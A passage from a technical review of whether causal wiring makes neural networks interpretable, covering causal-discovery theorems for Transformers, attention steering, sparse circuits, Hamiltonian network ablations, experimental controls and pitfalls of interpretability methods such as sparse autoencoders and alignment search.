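which measures how strongly the predicted distribution of x responds to a small change in z. The theorem states that z is a direct cause of x exactly when H is above zero. If x = 0.8a + noise, where a is a past value and the noise has a constant spread, the forecast changes by 0.8 for each unit of a and not at all for any other past value b. The arrow from a is therefore in the graph and the arrow from b is not.

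The proof needs four main assumptions:

- no hidden influence makes a variable useful for prediction when it is not a cause;
- every cause acts with a delay;
- the model sees far enough into the past to include all the causes;
- separate effects do not cancel exactly.

The first is often false. An approaching storm lowers the air pressure today and brings rain tomorrow. If nobody records the storm, a good forecast of rain will depend on the barometer, and H will be above zero even though the barometer does not cause rain. In the paper's simulations, the Transformer found more false arrows as the number of hidden variables grew. Passing its graph to a statistical method designed for hidden causes removed many of the false arrows.

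Despite the title, the theorem applies to any model that learns the right distribution, not only to Transformers. Every arrow runs forward in time, so the model only has to find which past values matter. The paper trains its Transformer to reduce squared error, which cannot reveal a cause that changes only the spread of a variable, as the experiments with *Mask2Cause* showed. Within these limits the method worked well, and it generally did better than older methods on complex simulated systems with plenty of data. The graph could be read from gradients in deep networks, but attention weights were a good guide only in networks with one layer.

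A second theorem does concern attention weights. In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) consider sequences in which each variable after the first few has exactly K direct causes, all earlier in the sequence. They use one attention layer with K heads and want each head to find a different cause.

Earlier proofs covered variables with a single cause. In them, training rewards attention to the variable that shares the most information with the target, which does not work when there are several causes. If the target shares 0.3 bits with one cause and 0.2 bits with another, every head gets the highest reward for attending only to the first, so none learns to attend to the second. Cheng and colleagues give each head its own measure of dependence, based on how one particular cause affects the target. They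 prove that training then leads each head to attend to its own cause in a reasonable number of steps, as long as the causes affect the target in different ways.

This is a narrower result than the title suggests. The researchers estimate the dependence between every pair of variables before training and assume that the estimates are accurate. Training maximises the sum of

dependence × attention

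over all heads and pairs, so each head only has to find the largest number in a list that it receives. Language models instead learn by predicting the next token, and the proof doesn't cover that objective.

### Pushing attention towards a graph

If a trained model's attention partly follows a causal graph, strengthening that tendency might improve the model. Li and colleagues did this in TabPFN without retraining it, by adding a fixed amount to the attention scores between the target and its causes. They tested this on 144 synthetic systems, using test data in which an intervention had broken a misleading link between the target and another variable. The average AUC rose by 0.011, or by 0.029 when they tuned the added amount on the same kind of change. Random graphs of the same density gave no such gain, which is good evidence that the graph's specific links mattered.

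Steering gave no reliable improvement on data from patients with spinal cord injuries, and the gain on synthetic data disappeared with a newer version of TabPFN. Steering can also make an explanation look more causal without improving the model's predictions. For one medical outcome, it raised the total importance of the causal variables from 2.73 to 4.24 times that of the others, while accuracy stayed the same.

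In *C²DLM*, Han, Shan and colleagues (2025) use training to steer attention instead. They fine-tuned LLaDA, a language model that starts with hidden text and fills it in gradually. Every token in LLaDA can attend to every other. They used a second language model to pick out the main concepts in worked solutions to problems and draw arrows from each step to the steps that depend on it. The training objective rewards attention that follows these arrows and penalises attention that runs against them, so the graph is a soft constraint.

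Attention weights alone can be misleading, because a token with a large weight may have a very short value vector. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, less than a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 1. Han and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the length of the value vector. Without this step, the average score on three tests fell from 65.9% to 61.3%, below the 64.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

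The method helped most when there were few training examples. On small Sudoku puzzles, it raised accuracy from 77.1% to 87.9% with 200 examples, but by less than one percentage point with 500 or 5,000. On six tests of mathematics, science and reasoning, the average gain was 1.3 points. On synthetic problems with solutions written in causal order, accuracy rose from 38.6% to 50.6%. But ordinary fine-tuning without written solutions reached 57.6%, so the method recovered only part of the accuracy the model lost by learning to write out the steps.

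The main ablations vary the strength of the guidance and remove technical parts of the method, but none replaces the graph with a random or reversed one. Some of the gain may therefore come from concentrating attention on important phrases, regardless of the direction of the graph's arrows. Han and colleagues also show that the fine-tuned model attends more to causal factors than to misleading ones, but the objective trains it to do this, so the result isn't independent evidence of causal reasoning.

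### Sparse weights without a known order

Training without a causal model can also make a network easier to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Like the randomised pathway models, these networks have few connections and no biological or physical order, but here training determines which connections remain.

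The researchers then looked for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still perform each of several simple tasks. They removed as many units as they could, replacing each with its average activation. When sparse and dense models had the same overall prediction error, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one unit detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. A person can follow every step. Researchers named these units after seeing what they did, whereas units in a pathway model are named before training and may never take on the roles their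 names describe.

For a given model size, removing more weights made the circuits clearer but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Nobody decides in advance what each unit should represent, so a scientist who wants a unit for soil water has to search for one after training and may not find it.

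## How to tell whether the wiring or the training made the difference

OpenAI's sparse language models became easier to trace without being given a known causal order. Networks wired to follow biological pathways or the central dogma also have fewer connections than ordinary networks, and often different inputs, labels or starting weights. Researchers have to test these differences separately before they can credit the causal order. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on networks with the laws of mechanics built in, and traced most of the networks' success to a part of the design that had received little credit.

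### Taking a Hamiltonian network apart

A Hamiltonian network predicts how a mechanical system, such as a pendulum, moves. It takes the positions q and momenta p and outputs a single number H, which stands for the system's energy. The motion then follows from

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

These networks predict simple mechanical systems much better than a neural ODE, an ordinary network that outputs the rates of change dq/dt and dp/dt directly. The usual explanations were that they conserve energy or that their motion is symplectic. If we plot each state as a point, with position on one axis and momentum on the other, symplectic motion can stretch a patch of points but never changes its area. The common form of the design also has a second-order structure, meaning position changes only through velocity and forces act only on momentum. Gruver and colleagues tested each property on simulated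 pendulums, with predictions 20 times as long as the training sequences.

The network conserves H, but H is only its learned version of the energy. Training constrains only the slopes of H, because the motion depends only on them. If the slope is wrong by 0.01 all along a path of length 100, the learned energy is wrong by 1 at the end. Among networks with the same prediction error, the Hamiltonian ones conserved the true energy no better than the neural ODEs. Anyone who read the output labelled "energy" as the system's energy could therefore be misled, even though the network conserves H exactly.

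To test symplecticity, the researchers added a penalty to the neural ODE. With one position and one momentum, the motion is symplectic if

∂(dq/dt)/∂q + ∂(dp/dt)/∂p = 0

and the penalty grows as this sum moves away from zero. Even at its best strength, the penalty barely improved long predictions. In some cases, the networks that came closest to being symplectic predicted worse.

The Hamiltonian network's advantage over the neural ODE came from its second-order structure. Gruver and colleagues set dq/dt equal to the velocity in the neural ODE and let the network learn only the acceleration. The neural ODE then matched the Hamiltonian network on many systems. Removing the same structure from the Hamiltonian network made it perform much worse.

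A gap remained for pendulums described by their joint angles. In those coordinates, the formula for the energy is much simpler than the one for the acceleration, so the Hamiltonian network has an easier function to learn. The gap disappeared for pendulums made of springs and described in x–y coordinates.

The simpler network also worked where energy is not conserved. On simulated walking robots, the second-order network predicted best, and the Hamiltonian networks predicted worse than plain neural ODEs on every system. But the plain neural ODE did best on a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, which Gruver and colleagues suspect is because Hamiltonian networks are hard to train on complex systems. They measured prediction, not interpretability, but their method of adding one ingredient at a time to the plain network and removing one at a time from the full design would work for both.

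### Rival explanations and their controls

A gain in interpretability has at least nine possible explanations besides the causal order, and each has its own control:

- Sparsity makes any network easier to trace. The control is randomised wiring with the same number of connections, ideally the same number for each unit.
- Any one-way order might work as well as the true one. The control reverses the arrows and changes nothing else.
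- A network with fewer weights may overfit less. The control is an ordinary network with the same number of weights.
- Pretrained inputs may already contain the structure. The control applies the read-out to the raw inputs.
- Weights transferred from an earlier model may suit one design better than another. The control trains every design from scratch, or starts them all with the same predictions.
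- Extra labels may give the units their meaning. The control gives the same labels to an unrestricted network.
- Selecting the data may make patterns clearer. The control is a random selection of the same size.
- One training run may have been lucky. The control retrains with many seeds and repeats every stage, including pretraining.
- The read-out may find structure anywhere. The control applies it to an untrained network and to one trained on shuffled labels.

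The pretrained networks that supply a model's inputs can be larger than the part the researcher trains. In the first Central Dogma Transformer, these frozen networks contain about 712 million weights, while Ota trained only about 60 million.

Extra supervision is easy to overlook because it can be one term in a long training objective. Ling and colleagues report that DoGMA's vectors separate cancer types more clearly than TMO-Net's, with a silhouette score of 0.628 against 0.368 (1 would be perfect separation). They suggest that pretraining guided by the central dogma is responsible, but that pretraining also includes a loss that uses labels to pull similar patients' vectors together. If the labels include cancer type, this loss would encourage the same clusters regardless of the direction of attention.

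A negative result needs controls as well. If a few genes predict the outcome almost perfectly on their own, a model built on real pathways will do no better than one built on random pathways. Caranzano and colleagues checked for this by removing the most predictive features in stages. The real and randomised models performed about equally well at every stage, so strong individual genes were probably not masking a benefit from the real pathways.

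The table lists the main controls for each case. Its last column uses the four senses of interpretability introduced at the start of the report: node meaning, faithfulness, stability over retraining and response to interventions.

| Case | Constraint | Controls run | Useful controls missing | Interpretability tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway networks for cancer and cells | Hard, with bypasses in some models | Random wiring, shuffled labels, uninformative differences between inputs removed, many seeds | Random wiring with hidden units compared to measurements | Stability; node meaning in a few models |
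| Central Dogma Transformers | Hard, with bypasses | Random DNA positions; one-stage design with unequal starting weights | Reversed order, two-way attention, raw inputs, untrained network | Faithfulness; response to interventions |
| DoGMA | Soft | Standard attention, no second-stage pretraining, blocked routes | Reversed penalty, standard attention without pretraining, repeated pretraining | Faithfulness |
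| Forward-only video models | Hard | Two-way attention | Clips played backwards; equally suitable starting weights in one study | None |
| Fly visual system | Hard | Untrained circuit, partial wiring, 50 seeds, shuffled wiring with an unfair start | Shuffled wiring trained fully from scratch | Node meaning, stability, response to interventions |
| River models | Hard equations with adjustable parameters | Nonsensical order, single store, no stores | Reversed order with the same stores and routes | Node meaning |
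| Climate networks | Hard choice of inputs | Inputs chosen at random, by correlation or by Lasso | Repeated climate simulations with retrained networks | None directly; only how tidy the explanations look |
| Concept graphs | Hard between concepts, with bypasses | Altered arrows, no graph, same labels without restrictions | Spread of corrections through altered graphs | Node meaning, response to interventions |
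| Generative models with a causal graph | Hard | Order only, wrong graph, reversed arrows | Tests with hidden variables | Response to interventions |
| Training on swapped activations | None; the objective supplies the structure | Standard training, extra labels, extra examples | Equally many swaps from a wrong causal model | Response to interventions |

### Crossing the wiring with the training objective

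To find out whether the wiring and the training objective strengthen each other's effects, researchers need a factorial design, in which they train a network with every combination of the two. Running each control separately doesn't show this. Joshi and colleagues recommend stating in advance the exact quantity to estimate, the interventions allowed, and the explanations that the evidence won't be able to distinguish.

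Let Y be the average interpretability score. The first subscript is 1 for real wiring and 0 for randomised wiring. The second is 1 if training includes an extra objective, such as labels for the hidden units, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

wiring effect = ½[(Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁)]

objective effect = ½[(Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + (Y₁₁ − Y₁₀)]

interaction = (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀)

For example, a laboratory could measure the activity of a pathway in some cancer patients, and a researcher could check how well each network's internal activity correlates with the measurements in patients kept out of training.

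| Invented scores | Without activity labels | With activity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised wiring | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Real wiring | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The wiring effect is ½(0.10 + 0.04) = 0.07, and the objective effect is ½(0.40 + 0.34) = 0.37. The interaction is 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, so the wiring adds less when the labels are present. Someone who compared only the full design with the plainest network would see a gain of 0.44 and might credit all of it to biology.

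The interaction is harder to measure than the wiring effect. If scores vary between runs with standard deviation s and each cell has n runs, the standard error is s/√n for the wiring effect and 2s/√n for the interaction. With s = 0.05 and five runs per cell, the standard errors are 0.022 and 0.045. The wiring effect of 0.07 would be fairly secure, but the interaction of −0.06 could easily be noise. Halving the interaction's standard error takes four times as many runs. Each run with randomised wiring should use a new randomisation.

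The size of the interaction between wiring and labels also depends on how improvement is measured. Without labels, the real wiring raises the score from 0.40 to 0.50, which closes 17% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. With labels, it raises the score from 0.80 to 0.84, which closes 20% of the gap. Measured this way, the wiring helps about equally in both cases.

Ling and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of wiring and training for DoGMA, so how the two interact remains unknown. Adding a third wiring with the arrows reversed would also test whether the direction of the arrows matters.

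### When only one network has named units

The scores in the four cells are comparable only if the researcher measures them in the same way. If the score for the real wiring comes from the unit named after the pathway, and the score for the randomised wiring comes from a probe trained on a whole layer, the difference reflects the method of measurement as well as the wiring. But the researcher can't simply use the named unit in both networks, because no unit in the randomised network corresponds to the pathway.

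Caranzano and colleagues compared the importance of inputs, which avoids the problem but does not test the hidden units. To compare hidden units, the researcher can train the same kind of probe on the same layer of every network and on the raw inputs, using the same labelled examples. The probe measures how much information about the pathway is available, but not whether a single unit holds it.

To test single units, the researcher can search each network for the unit that best matches a pathway's measured activity. That match must then be scored on a different set of patients, because with 100 patients and 1,000 units of pure noise, the best match will typically have a correlation of about a third by chance. If another unit in the network with real wiring matches the pathway better than the unit named after it, the label is on the wrong unit.

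*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) compares two networks without labelling their internal parts. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by changing parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task. They then test whether each network's internal activity is more similar to its own variants' activity than to the other network's, allowing for linear transformations. If it is not, the two networks probably solve the task in the same way.

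They tested this on networks hand-built to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. On a scale from 0 to 1, four methods based on sorting had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to methods based on counting. If the same comparison were made between a network with real wiring and one with randomised wiring, a high score would suggest that the real wiring had not changed how the network computes. A low score would show that the two networks compute differently, but not which is closer to the cell. The comparison also requires knowing which parts of each network do not matter.

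### Good scores on random networks

The choice of read-out matters more when the search for meaning happens after training. A popular read-out is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. A language model then describes what the texts that activate a feature have in common, and uses that description to predict where else the feature is active. The more accurate the predictions, the more interpretable the feature is rated.

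Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this read-out to language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and to copies of those models with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they also replaced the vector for each word or word fragment with fresh noise every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about the level of guessing. A network can therefore score badly on this read-out, but it can also score well without having learned anything.

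A likely reason is that text has a simple structure, which random weights preserve. If the same word always enters as the same vector, a feature can respond to that word even in a random network, and "active on the word *river*" is an easy description to verify. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens. In trained networks, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Measuring how widely each feature's activity spread across tokens therefore revealed a difference between random and trained networks that the interpretability score did not show.

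The result has limits, since trained networks scored clearly higher than random ones in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work on chess, where sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They claim only that a high average score is not enough to show that the method has found something in a trained language model, not that it finds nothing there.

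In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the autoencoder used to read the network instead of the network itself. They kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 for targeted edits to the language model, compared with 0.72. In one version, the feature directions could still turn by up to 37 degrees during training, which leaves some room for learning.

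They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, even though they accounted for 71% of the variance. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce a network's activity well and still divide it into the wrong parts. For a pathway or river network, an equivalent check would be to run the whole procedure, including any search for matching units, on an untrained copy.

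### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Swapping activations between runs seems to be a more demanding test, because the network's answers have to change as a causal model predicts. But in an ordinary network, the researcher first has to find where each variable is. Distributed alignment search does this by training a reversible map from activations to new coordinates, while keeping the network's weights fixed. It swaps one of those coordinates between runs, then converts the result back into activations.

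Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that an arbitrarily complex map can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The network also needs enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

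This is because the activations still identify the whole input. A sufficiently complex map can treat them as entries in a lookup table and make every swap produce an activation that gives the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

This also happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to". With a complex map, language models with random weights passed the swap test perfectly for an algorithm that solves this task. A complex map also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that could not do the task. Linear maps gave more sensible results, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

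The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it will work on new data. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, its accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a better safeguard than testing on more examples of the same kind. Sutter and colleagues also advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly.

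*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) argues for that limit on the grounds that later parts of a system can easily use information that a linear map can extract. The paper also notes that small recurrent networks can store sequences in clearly non-linear ways, so a linear search could miss a variable that the network uses.

Linear maps can also find variables that are not there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to more than 9, so a 1 carries over to the tens. In 18 + 11 = 29, nothing carries. If the first sum takes its carry from the second, the answer should become 81.

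A simplified version shows how a network can pass this test without using the carry. Suppose one internal quantity, c, is 1 if there is a carry and 0 otherwise, but no later step uses it. Another, s, is normally 0, and raising it by 1 adds 10 to the answer. The researcher's map defines new coordinates

u = c,  w = s − c

so that converting back gives s = w + u. For 27 + 64, u = 1 and w = −1. Taking u = 0 from the other sum gives s = −1, which lowers the answer from 91 to 81. The swap in the other direction raises 29 to 39. Every swap gives the right answer, but only because the map connected c to s.

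The researchers found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 99.1% of two-digit sums. After they removed the two dimensions they had found with the map, the model still solved 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left accuracy at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points. The small extra loss may be real, but the model does not depend on those two dimensions for most sums. The researchers acknowledge that it could be compensating for their removal.

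One suggested check is to look at where ordinary inputs lie before any swap. If the network uses a feature, inputs with different values of it already lie in regions that produce different answers. With a parasite feature, one direction separates inputs with different values of the feature, but a different direction changes the answer.

In a wired network, the location of each named unit is fixed before training, so the researcher doesn't have to search for a map from concepts to units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under every corresponding intervention without this showing where each variable is stored, so the researcher also has to assign each concept its own block of units. Wiring can supply that assignment in advance, and the researcher can then test it by swapping activations. To compare the wired network with an ordinary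 one, the researcher also has to run the same search on both, using the same kind of map. Otherwise the ordinary network may pass the swap test only because its map had more freedom.

### Interventions the network never meets

A swap can also create a combination of activations that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. The paper reports shifts of this kind with three common methods, including alignment search and sparse autoencoders.

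Pushing activations outside their normal range is harmless if the change doesn't affect what later layers compute. For example, if a later layer computes 2a + b, raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves its output the same. The result can be misleading if the unusual activations switch on a part of the network that is normally inactive. The answer may then change as predicted, but through a route that the network does not use on ordinary inputs.

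Whether a shift matters depends on whether a researcher claims that a unit can change the answer or that it normally does. The second claim needs more evidence. Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the training of the alignment map to keep swapped activations close to natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion weights, this reduced the shift without lowering accuracy on the swap test. They present it as a first step, because activations that look natural can still affect the answer through computations the model doesn't normally use.

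The same concern applies to wired networks. In a river model, a hydrologist could raise the soil store only to levels that occur in the records, and set the other stores to values that occur alongside those levels. If predicted flow then responds as it does in a real catchment, that is evidence about the model's normal behaviour. The hydrologist should run the same test on an untrained network, a network with its stores wired in a nonsensical order, and a plain LSTM with a probe.
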